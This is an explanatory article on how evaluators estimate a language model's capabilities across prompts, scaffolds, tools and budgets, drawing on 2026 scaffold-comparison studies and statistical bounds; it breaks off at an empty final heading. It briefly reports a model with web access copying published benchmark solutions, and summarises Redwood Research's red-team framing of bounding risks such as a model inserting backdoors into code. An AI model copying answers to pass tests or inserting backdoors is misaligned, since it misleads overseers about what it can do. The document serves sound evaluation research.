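# Estimating what an AI model can do when most ways of using it go untested

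## What a configuration is, and which score to estimate

To find out what a large language model can do, evaluators give it a set of tasks and count how many it gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, companies use them to choose between products, and safety teams use them to judge whether a model could help somebody break into a computer network or make a pathogen. But a score depends on the wording of the request, the software the model runs in, the tools it can use and how much computing it may use, as well as on the model itself. These choices combine into far more ways of running a model than anyone can test, and the people who later use the model may pick ways that no evaluator tried. So the evaluator has to decide which score to estimate, and then estimate it from a small sample.

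A shopkeeper with forty scanned receipts wants to know what she spent last year in each category. She could paste the text of the receipts into a chat window and ask for the totals, and the model would answer in one go. Or she could run the same model inside a program that lets it open the files, write a short script to add up the figures, compare the result with her bank statement and start again if the two disagree. Although the model is identical in both cases, it may well get the totals right more often with the program.

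The prompt is the text she gives the model. The program is a scaffold, the software that builds the model's context (the text it receives at each step), runs its tools and decides when to stop. Many papers from 2026 call it a harness. Tools are functions outside the model, such as a calculator, a search engine or a command line. The inference budget is how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), how much time or how many attempts a model may use on a task. A configuration is one complete way of running a model. It consists of the prompt, scaffold, tools, inference budget and sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The configuration space is the set of all configurations under consideration. Elicitation means finding configurations, or light retraining, that bring out a model's best performance. Under-elicitation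 means testing a model in ways that show less than it can do.

The boundary between a model and its configuration is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat a language model as a single mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores every token that could come next. They count everything else, even the routine that cuts text into tokens, among the "background conditions" of a test, like the lighting in a room where somebody is inspecting vases. They add that any feature held constant across evaluations may as well count as part of the model. A company's hidden instructions to its chatbot, which no customer can change, would then be part of the model for someone studying how customers use the chatbot, but part of the configuration for the company's engineers. The same model therefore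 has a different configuration space for each group of people who can run it.

Scaffolds are the least familiar part of a configuration. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical work, defines a scaffold as three procedures. One builds the context, one carries out the model's action and records what happened, and one decides whether to stop. The three run in a loop. In the receipts example, the scaffold gives the model the instruction and a list of files. The model outputs a command to open receipt 7, and the scaffold opens it, adds the contents to the history and builds a new context. When the history grows too long, the scaffold may summarise the older receipts. If the summary omits a figure, the total will be wrong even if the model adds correctly.

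The score can now have an exact definition. Write p₁(c) for the chance that the model solves task 1 under configuration c, p₂(c) for task 2, and so on up to task n. Then

S(c) = (p₁(c) + p₂(c) + … + pₙ(c)) / n

is the model's true success rate, from 0 to 1, on that fixed set of tasks. Because models pick their tokens partly at random, an evaluator who runs 100 tasks once and counts 58 successes has an estimate of S(c), and would probably get a slightly different one tomorrow. Fixing the tasks also sets aside the question of whether they resemble the work people want done. Harding and Sharadin call a mismatch of that kind an operationalisation gap, and no amount of testing further configurations will close it.

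### Counting the configurations

Suppose an evaluator has ten choices to make: the wording of the instruction, the number of worked examples in the prompt, how much step-by-step reasoning to ask for, the scaffold, the set of tools, how to handle long histories, the temperature, the token limit, the number of attempts, and what happens after a tool call fails. If each choice has just four options, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. If running all the tasks once under one configuration costs $50, testing every configuration once would cost about $52 million.

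The example is invented, but its price per configuration is not high. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of scaffolds on realistic computer work, reports average charges of about $0.25 per task, or roughly $68 for one pass through its 274 general tasks. The number of options is also modest, since an instruction can be worded in far more than four ways. An eleventh choice with four options would raise the cost of testing every configuration past $200 million. With ten choices and $5,000, the evaluator can test 100 configurations, about one in every 10,500.

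### Five numbers an evaluator might want

How to use those 100 tests depends on who needs the estimate. Five quantities cover most needs, and real data show how much they can differ. The table gives the scores of two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, under the seven scaffolds that Yao and colleagues compared, ordered from Qwen's worst to its best.

| Model | Goose | Nanobot | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Hermes | Codex | OpenCode |
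|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 | 34.3 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.7 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 58.9 | 59.3 |

These are average marks out of 100, with partial credit for partly finished work, so they are a proxy for the success rate S(c). Each average comes from a single run per task. If the results on different tasks are independent, the standard error of each average is at most about three points, so the order of Qwen's five better scores is uncertain, but its scores with Goose and Nanobot are clearly lower.

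The average under a usage distribution weights each configuration by its share of the use that interests the evaluator. If w(c) is that share for configuration c, the average is the sum of w(c) × S(c) over all configurations. A company needs this number to forecast how many of its customers' requests a model will complete. Qwen's average is 52.8 with equal weights on the seven scaffolds, but equal weights assume that users are spread evenly across them. If half the users ran Goose and the rest were spread evenly over the other six scaffolds, the average would be 41.6, and if nine in ten ran OpenCode, it would be 63.7.

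Quantiles show how scores vary across uses, which an average hides. The median is the score that half of all use reaches or exceeds. Under equal weights, Qwen's median is 61.7, almost nine points above its average, because two very bad scaffolds pull down the average but not the median. Somebody who has to promise customers a minimum standard would choose a lower quantile, perhaps the score that 90% of use reaches, which is 25.9 in this row. If the promise covered only 70% of use, the score could rise to 58.3, so a small change in a contract's wording can change the promised score by more than 30 points.

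The maximum is the highest score of any configuration in the space. It matters when one working configuration is enough to do damage. For example, if some combination of prompt and scaffold lets a model find exploitable flaws in a power company's software, whoever discovers it can publish it for anyone to use. Qwen's maximum across the seven scaffolds in the table is 65.1, with OpenCode, but an untested scaffold might score higher.

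Nobody searches the whole space, though, and for many purposes the useful number is the best score found with a given amount of effort. An engineer with a week to set up a system wants to know what score they can reach in that time, and a security agency may worry about a criminal group with a few people and a few thousand dollars. Suppose the searcher picks scaffolds at random from the seven and keeps the best. The best score averages 52.8 after one try, 61.2 after two and 63.3 after three, compared with 65.1 after trying all seven. The result still depends on luck, because one of the 21 possible pairs is Goose and Nanobot, and a searcher who drew that pair would believe that Qwen can score no higher than 34.3.

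The minimum score is useful to people who are responsible for the worst case but do not control the set-up, such as the managers of a hospital where each department chooses its own software. Qwen's minimum is 25.9.

The minimum and maximum scores help distinguish between models only if the space of configurations is sensibly bounded. Over all conceivable configurations, the minimum is close to 0 for every model, because a model with a budget of one token fails nearly everything. The maximum is close to 1 for every model that can copy out answers, because the prompt could contain them.

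The choice of quantity can reverse a comparison, so the question of which model is more capable has no answer until the buyer specifies a quantity. Qwen scores higher than Gemma on the maximum (65.1 to 59.6) and the median (61.7 to 58.9), but lower on the equal-weight average (52.8 to 57.2) and the minimum (25.9 to 52.2).

### What people mean by "capability"

The word "capability" does not settle which score to estimate, because researchers use it in several ways. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of open problems, notes that the field has no agreed definition. It asks researchers to state which one they are using, so that papers studying different things do not appear to contradict each other.

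Two recent papers define capability differently. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning, sorts tasks by the model's chance of solving them within a computing budget. Tasks with a chance near zero are out of reach, and the model has the capability for tasks where its chance exceeds a chosen threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. This definition fixes a budget and a standard of success, but two evaluators who phrase a task differently could still sort it differently. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test conditions, because one failure may come from an ambiguous question or a misread answer. Capability in this sense is closer to an average than to a best case.

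According to Harding and Sharadin, machine-learning practitioners use yet another working definition: a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does it. In the notation above, the model has the capability if the maximum of S(c) clears a threshold, however many other configurations fail. The word "reliably" is essential, as Harding and Sharadin show by imagining a program that picks every token at random. The program could, on some run, produce a correct proof of a hard theorem, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems.

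The definitions reflect a dispute about what a test measures. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model and scaffold jointly produce every benchmark score. People read the score as a fact about the model when they compare models, about the benchmark when they track progress in the field, and about the whole agent when they decide what to deploy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues think only the last reading makes sense as it stands, and the other two require separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Wang and colleagues also treat an agent's score as a property of the pair, and they cite research according to which a score reflects the model only if the scaffold leaves the decisions to the model. If the shopkeeper's scaffold had already sorted and added up her receipts, and the model only had to lay out the table,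 a perfect result would be poor evidence about the model's bookkeeping.

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. Evaluators can run every model in one disclosed scaffold, or run every model in every scaffold and report how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Harding and Sharadin argue that relying on a single common set-up can be unfair. People compare models because they expect them to differ internally, and models that differ internally will also differ in which external conditions hold them back. In the table, for example, Qwen is 27 points behind Gemma in Goose but six points ahead in OpenCode. When Yao and colleagues compared Qwen's runs in different scaffolds, some of the trouble they found was in how it selected tools, which looks more like a bad fit between the model and its tools than like not knowing how to do the work.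 Harding and Sharadin would give each model the conditions that suit it best. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the winner would still be a combination of model and scaffold.

Another approach starts from the decision that a test is meant to inform. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability as an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve, on some measure of risk, in a particular deployment. The evaluator chooses the measure, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month, builds tasks that resemble the dangerous work, pushes the model to do as well as it can on them, and extrapolates to the deployment. Low scores don't affect this bound if another configuration scores higher. Qwen's 25.9 in Goose matters only because an evaluator who had tested Goose alone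 might have announced a bound that anyone could exceed by using OpenCode.

Zhang and colleagues are right about what a single measurement is. But an official who must decide whether a model is safe to release cannot do much with seven facts about seven pairs, because the danger may lie in a pair that nobody has run. The official needs an upper bound on the maximum score, which tests do not provide directly. Each tested configuration gives only a lower bound on that maximum, subject to some noise. For a success rate, 1 is always a correct upper bound but a useless one, so the difficulty is in justifying a smaller number.

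Redwood Research bounds what human attackers could achieve by having a red team (people whom the evaluator pays to attack the system) stand in for them. The bound holds if the red team is better at attacking the system than the real attackers are. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than lone terrorists. No team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, so evaluators have to repeat the exercise as people publish better scaffolds. Capability in this sense is the best score found with a given amount of effort, and that amount depends on the likely opponent.

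### Revealing a skill and supplying it

Anyone who searches hard for a high score may find a configuration that solves the task for the model. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly outputs 57 without adding the numbers. If every prompt in a test contained its answer like this, the model would succeed reliably, and by the practitioners' definition it could do addition.

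They fix the definition by making it conditional. A model can do a thing if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at that thing. They call this "trying" for short, without claiming that models have intentions. To find out whether a model was trying to add, the evaluator makes one change to the input that affects the sum and another that doesn't. If the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, a model that adds will output 58, while a model that copies will still output 57. If the evaluator replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", a model that adds will give the same answer as before. If the prompt had asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the answer would probably change. The evaluator discards the answers that fail these checks and computes the success rate on the rest, which is weak evidence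 if few answers are left.

The definition also accounts for refusals. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to decline harmful requests mostly makes it try less often, and leaves its success rate when it does try about the same. They acknowledge that if the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. To address this, they suggest counting only what the model has some real probability of doing. The checks also have practical limits. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input affects the answer, which leaves almost nothing harmless to vary.

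Tools are a harder case, because a model with a calculator passes both checks even though the calculator did the sum. The answer changes with the numbers and stays the same when the question is reworded. The checks separate copying from computing, but they cannot show which part of the system did the computing. Prompts can also make it hard to tell what the model could already do. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that could add and that learned to multiply from a prompt explaining each step of the procedure. It is unclear whether the prompt revealed a skill or taught one, and they list the distinction as an open research question. Light retraining raises the same question. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model, but they accept success after very little retraining as indirect evidence that the old one already had the ability.

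Anwar and colleagues point to game theory for a way to divide credit between a model and its tools. The Shapley value averages what each part adds to the score over every order in which the parts could join. Suppose a model scores 0.2 alone, a tool scores 0 alone, and together they score 0.9. If the model joins first, it adds 0.2 and the tool adds 0.7. If the tool joins first, it adds 0 and the model adds 0.9. The averages are 0.55 for the model and 0.35 for the tool. These values do not predict how the model would do with a different tool, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether this is the right way to divide the credit.

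The estimate depends on whether the supplied help will be available when people use the model and whether it works on tasks outside the test, so an evaluator often doesn't need to decide whose skill it is. A calculator meets both conditions, unlike a list of answers to the test questions. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish claims about models from claims about their users. For example, novice programmers may be able to write malware with a model that could not write it alone. A safety evaluator cares about what the novices can do, so the configuration space should include the tools they really have.

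The evaluator has to set the boundary of the configuration space before estimating a score. Suppose that in the million-configuration example, one of the four tool sets includes a web search that finds published solutions to the test tasks. A quarter of the configurations, or 262,144, use that tool set. If the model scores 0.95 with it and 0.5 without it, an evaluator who includes it will report an average of 0.61 and a maximum of 0.95, although the model gets only half of the tasks right when it can't look up the solutions.

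## How much the configuration changes the score

An evaluator who can run only 100 tests has to find out early how much the score varies between configurations. If all configurations score nearly the same, a few tests are enough, and the rest are better used on more tasks. If the scores vary widely, a few tests could give any result between the worst score and the best. The evaluator can measure the variation with a pilot study that runs several very different configurations more than once each.

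The repeats are necessary because a model rarely gets the same score twice, even in the same configuration on the same tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a comparison of scaffolds for coding, cites an experiment in which ten reruns of a single set-up gave scores up to 6 points apart. An evaluator who tries two scaffolds once each and finds a gap of 4 points therefore can't tell whether the scaffold made any difference.

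### Telling a configuration effect from noise

Liu and Han's data show how the calculation works. They tested the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check whether the fixes work. They ran the model twice in each of three scaffolds. It scored 82.7% and 84.0% in Claude Code, 82.7% and 80.9% in mini-SWE-agent, and 82.9% and 84.3% in OpenCode.

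The evaluator first measures the noise. For two runs, the rerun variance is half the squared difference between them, which gives 0.85, 1.62 and 0.98 for the three scaffolds, or 1.15 on average. The next step is to average each scaffold's two runs (83.35, 81.8 and 83.6) and take the variance of those averages, which is 0.95. Some of that is still noise, because an average of two runs keeps half the rerun variance. So the evaluator subtracts it:

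variance between configurations = variance of the averages − rerun variance ÷ runs per configuration

The estimated variance between scaffolds is 0.95 − 0.57 = 0.38. Its square root, about 0.6 points, is the typical distance between one scaffold's true score and the average of all such scaffolds. The variance estimate is rough because it uses only three scaffolds with two runs each. If it comes out negative, the evaluator treats it as zero.

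A single run of each scaffold could have misled the evaluator in either direction. In the first run, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and the difference was statistically significant even after Liu and Han corrected for multiple comparisons. With both runs combined, no difference was significant.

The number of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. Liu and Han call the share of tasks whose result changes between two runs the flip rate. In a rerun, each change is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so with a flip rate of f on n tasks, the difference between two runs has a standard error of √(f/n). At a flip rate of 13%, that is 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. An evaluator has a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 5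 points on the larger set. On the smaller set, by Liu and Han's more exact calculation, the evaluator would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time. Running each configuration three times instead of once divides the standard error by √3. At $50 a run, a pilot with eight configurations and three runs of each costs $1,200, about a quarter of a $5,000 budget.

### Reading the variance components

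When the pilot includes several models, the variation in results has five sources. Some tasks are harder than others for every model. Some models do better than others in every scaffold, and some scaffolds improve every model's results. A particular scaffold may also suit a particular model unusually well or poorly, which statisticians call an interaction. The fifth source is rerun noise, the variation that remains when the same model repeats the same tasks in the same scaffold.

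Qwen3.8-27B's score of 25.9 in Goose illustrates the interaction between model and scaffold. Across the ten models and seven scaffolds that Yao and colleagues compared, the average score was 65.0. Qwen averaged 12.2 points below that, and Goose averaged 2.5 points below it. If the two deficits added up, Qwen would have scored about 50.3 in Goose. Its actual score was 24.4 points lower, and that difference is the interaction. Because of such interactions, predictions based only on averages can be badly wrong for an untested pair.

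Zhang and colleagues chose three models that placed close together on a coding leaderboard, built three scaffolds of increasing sophistication, and ran each model with each scaffold twice on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in each run, from which all the components except the task can be worked out by hand.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
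|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52, 53 | 57, 56 | 66, 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55, 55 | 59, 58 | 64, 63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52, 52 | 59, 59 | 61, 60 |

The three scaffolds average 53.2, 58.0 and 63.2, while the three models average 58.2, 59.0 and 57.2. Over the 18 runs, the squared deviations sum to 346, of which 300 comes from the scaffold, 10 from the model, 33 from the interaction between them and 3 from reruns. The scaffold therefore accounts for 87% of the variation and the model for 3%.

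Those percentages reflect the choice of models and scaffolds as much as any general pattern. Zhang and colleagues picked similar models and dissimilar scaffolds, and they say they don't expect the ratio to hold everywhere. The rerun share of 1% also looks too low. If one task in ten flipped between pass and fail from one run to the next, the difference between two runs of 100 tasks would have a standard error of about 3 points, yet the scores in all nine pairs of runs in the table are within one point of each other.

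Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired a popular coding benchmark and ran each of three models in each of three scaffolds, once per task, on the 642 remaining tasks. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65% combines random variation between reruns with differences in how well a model or scaffold suits a particular task, and these can't be separated when each combination attempts each task only once.

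The scaffold's 0.29% is a share of the variance in single successes and failures, most of which disappears when the evaluator averages over 642 tasks, so it understates how much the scaffold affects average scores. Only the model, scaffold and interaction shares count toward the variance among the nine average scores. They add up to 3.30%, and the scaffold accounts for 9% of that total and the interaction for 11%. Wang and colleagues found similar proportions when they split the variance of average scores from five models in five scaffolds, with each combination run three times on medical tasks.

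| Study | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, coding | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% |
| Dan and colleagues, coding | 80% | 9% | 11% | not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, medical work | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

Even within the medical study, the share of variance each factor explained depended on the kind of task. When models had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and interaction together explained 40% of the variance. On workflows that models rarely completed, rerun noise alone explained 40%.

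Differences between models can also disappear from the scores when the scaffold does the task for them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model in it scored 96.8. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and checked the submitted records against the true ones, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. A pilot run entirely in the original scaffold would have made all the models look equally capable.

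### Large gaps and small ones

In single runs on the general tasks, Yao and colleagues found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst scaffolds for nine of the ten models. The gap for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, was 39.2 points. On 26 further tasks that involved images or other non-text material, Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw.

The size of the gap also depends on how success is measured. GLM-5.3's average scores in OpenCode and Codex were only 1.7 points apart, but the share of tasks it fully completed was 13.5 percentage points higher in OpenCode. An evaluator whose customers can't use incomplete work should count only fully completed tasks as successes in the pilot.

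In September 2026, ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a scaffold that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one for comparing models, but that score greatly understates how well the model can do on such puzzles.

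Zhang and colleagues collected more cases from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. Leaderboard comparisons like these can mix the scaffold's effect with other differences. Dan and colleagues, who later repaired SWE-bench Pro, report that one leading model with internet access copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the old tasks. When they blocked the site hosting the solutions, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. If one scaffold allowed web access and another did not, part of the gap between their scores could come from copying.

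Studies that compare configuration changes with reruns mostly give smaller estimates of the configuration's effect. Liu and Han ran seven models in their three scaffolds without internet access. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as a rerun. Changing the model flipped 26%. Although the scaffolds give a model quite different tools, it edited nearly the same files after a scaffold change as after a rerun.

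On the larger set, Liu and Han tested four models, which gives twelve comparisons between two scaffolds. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the gap between scaffolds lay entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four involved OpenCode with one of two Qwen models, and in two of those the measured gap was below 5 points. Even with no detectable difference in how many tasks it solved, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode.

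Dan and colleagues had similar results for two of their three models. Scores differed across scaffolds by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 points for Kimi K3, but both models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help. The third model, Inkling, solved 84.1% in a scaffold called Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode.

In February 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI models' time horizons, tested whether its own simple scaffolds were holding models back. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, their developers' own scaffolds, with the same models in METR's scaffolds. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in only 14.5%.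 Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the result. METR warns that its versions of the two products were rough and that better prompting might help them moderately.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is noise. The best of seven scores will be higher than the worst even if the scaffolds are equally good. Suppose that reruns flipped 13% of outcomes on Yao and colleagues' general tasks, as they did on Liu and Han's hardest tasks. Each score would then have a random error of about 1.5 points, and the gap between the best and worst of seven identical scaffolds would average about 4 points. Gaps of 5 points are not much larger than that, although partial credit makes the comparison rough.

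One scaffold, Nanobot, is responsible for much of the rest. It gave the lowest score for six of the ten models, which would be very unlikely if the scaffolds were equally good. Without it, the gap shrinks to 4 points or less for five models. Yao and colleagues also chose the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and tested that choice on others. Compared with using a single scaffold for every model, this changed average marks by at most 0.14 points, although it raised the rate of complete successes by about 2.5 points. So most of the small differences in average marks between scaffolds don't carry over to new tasks.

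Noise cannot explain gaps of 37 or 39 points. Some very large gaps come from a bad connection between the scaffold and the test. The code that connects them, called an adapter, passes the task to the scaffold and collects the finished work. Liu and Han point out that in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of general-purpose scaffolds on coding tasks, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point difference is larger than any gap between two scaffolds described above. METR looked for such faults by reading the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds. It found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and it rescored them.

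Whether an evaluator should repair a broken adapter depends on who else uses it. If only the evaluator does, the low score describes a configuration that nobody will use. If customers install the same adapter, its failures should count in an estimate of the model's average performance across their use, but they matter much less in an estimate of its maximum performance.

Other gaps come from a limit that one scaffold handles badly. On Liu and Han's larger set, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because of a cap on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when it reaches the cap, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the cap, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the cap on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. An increase was expected, but this one could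 still be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a limit by switching off parts of a scaffold one at a time. Without summaries of earlier steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of space for its history in 67 of 72 attempts at long browser tasks, and its score fell by 0.39 on a scale of 0 to 1. But they had deliberately set a small limit. In ordinary scaffolds with the models' full context windows, summarising happened in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so it could explain little of the difference between scaffolds. On calculation and record-searching tasks, scaffolds differed mostly in how often the model delivered an answer. Answer rates differed by as much as 0.54, while scores on the questions the model answered in every scaffold usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06.

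This also explains why the same scaffold can be good for one model and bad for another. A limit affects only the models that reach it, and models differ in how much they write, how many steps they take and which tools they call correctly. A scaffold's effect also depends on the tasks. OpenCode was Qwen3.8-27B's worst scaffold in Liu and Han's coding tests but its best in Yao and colleagues' office and computer work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scaffolds differed by about 0.6 points on the 445 tasks, but by about 7 points on the 45 hardest, using the same calculation. This model had the widest gap on the hard tasks, so 7 points is not typical, but an evaluator who ran the pilot only on easy tasks would have missed it.

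The maturity of the scaffolds explains another part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold could not retry failed tool calls and did not compress its history, and its runs often used up the 50 steps allowed. Moving to the full scaffold added 8.5 to 13 points. Liu and Han compared finished products, whose developers have already fixed many such problems, and they cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain for a fixed model. A mature scaffold can still be simple. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool and does not manage its history, but it did about as well as Claude Code.

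Swapping one well-tested scaffold for another will probably change the score by a few points if the tasks are well within both scaffolds' limits. A new scaffold, a hastily written adapter or unusually long tasks could change it by tens of points. The pilot should include some of the hardest tasks and at least one scaffold that differs greatly from the others, and the evaluator should read the failed attempts before treating a low score as typical.

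### Prompt wording

Prompt formatting has also produced large gaps in scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a prompt, while keeping its meaning the same. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from that year, differed by up to 76 points between formats. Current models may not vary as much.

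Some of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra" with one prompt and "The capital is Canberra" with another. A program that accepts only the exact word marks the second answer wrong, so the score falls even though both answers are correct. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks. When they replaced rigid matching with a language model that judged the meaning of each answer, scores varied much less between prompts, and the models' rankings became more consistent.

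A lenient scorer can hide real failures. In the data-collection benchmark that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined, the original scorer checked the form of the submission and gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987. Strict scoring is also sometimes the right choice. If a payroll program crashes on an extra word in the model's output, a correct answer in the wrong format is a failure for the company using the program. The evaluator should score answers the way the user will receive them, and then measure how much the wording still matters.

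A pilot can do this by taking two or three wordings and rerunning each, as with scaffolds. It helps to try the wordings in more than one scaffold, because the effect of the wording can depend on the scaffold. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study of coding models in which researchers rewrote tasks without changing their meaning. The model that held up best under the rewriting was different in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode.

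## What a sample of configurations shows about the rest

Suppose an evaluator spends $10,000 testing 200 of the 1,048,576 configurations in the earlier example, less than 0.02% of them, and the scores average 0.40. If the evaluator chose the 200 at random, they can estimate the average over all the configurations to within about 10 points, but if they chose whichever were convenient, they may learn almost nothing about it. Neither method gives a useful upper limit on the best score.

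### Averaging over unknown choices

A company that does not know which configuration the next customer will use can still forecast success by averaging the success rates of all configurations, weighted by how often each is used. This average, A, is the sum of w(c) × S(c) over every configuration. Statisticians call this marginalising over the configurations.

Suppose configurations differ only in scaffold and prompt length. 70% of customers use scaffold X and 30% use scaffold Y, and half of each group write short prompts and half write long ones. With X, the model scores 0.6 on short prompts and 0.5 on long ones. With Y, it scores 0.2 and 0.4. The weighted average is 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.475. The company can also average over prompt length alone, which gives 0.55 for X and 0.30 for Y. These separate averages are more useful to a customer who has already chosen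 a scaffold.

This sum has four terms. In general, k choices with m options each give mᵏ terms, so ten choices of four options give about a million terms, and twenty give about 1.1 trillion. An exact average requires the score of every configuration that anyone uses, because an untested one could have any score.

If choices did not interact, each option would raise or lower the score by a fixed amount whatever the other choices were. The evaluator would then need only 31 numbers, a baseline score and three differences for each of the ten choices. But Qwen3.8-27B scored 24.4 points lower in Goose than adding fixed amounts would predict. Statistical models that estimate scores for untested configurations rely on regularities like fixed effects, so their estimates go wrong where the regularities fail.

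### Bounds without assumptions

The most cautious evaluator assumes only that the untested scores lie between 0 and 1. The economist Charles Manski worked out what follows from this kind of assumption. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the range of possible averages when some outcomes are missing. If the tested configurations make up a share t of all use and average a, then

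lowest possible average = a × t

highest possible average = a × t + (1 − t)

The average score is lowest if every untested configuration scores 0 and highest if every one scores 1. If all configurations are weighted equally, 200 tests cover 0.00019 of the space, so the average lies between 0.00008 and 0.99989. The width of this range equals the untested share, so the evaluator would have to test 80% of the space to narrow it to 0.2, at a cost of about $42 million.

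According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for missing survey data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too wide. The bounds are more informative when use is concentrated in a few configurations and those are tested. If the 200 tested configurations include the default settings of the most popular products, they might account for 60% of all use. An average of 0.40 on that 60%, weighted by use, would then put the overall average between 0.24 and 0.64.

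The same method works for quantiles. If 40% of use is untested, setting all the untested scores to 0 gives the lowest possible median, and setting them all to 1 gives the highest. The median over all use must then lie between the scores one-sixth and five-sixths of the way up the tested use, ranked from lowest to highest score.

Running more tests of the same kind may not narrow the estimate. Suppose four scaffolds each account for a quarter of all use, and an evaluator tests only one of them, their own. Even if they run every configuration that includes this scaffold and find an average of exactly 0.40, the overall average could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.85. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this an identification problem, meaning that the uncertainty remains however large the sample grows. Reporting 0.40 as the model's average across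 all four scaffolds would be what he calls "wishful extrapolation".

Assumptions can narrow the range. If the evaluator assumes the other three scaffolds together average within 0.15 of the tested one, the overall average must lie between 0.29 and 0.51. But a reader who has seen a model's score vary by 39 points between scaffolds may not accept the assumption. Stronger assumptions narrow the range further but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

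### What random selection adds

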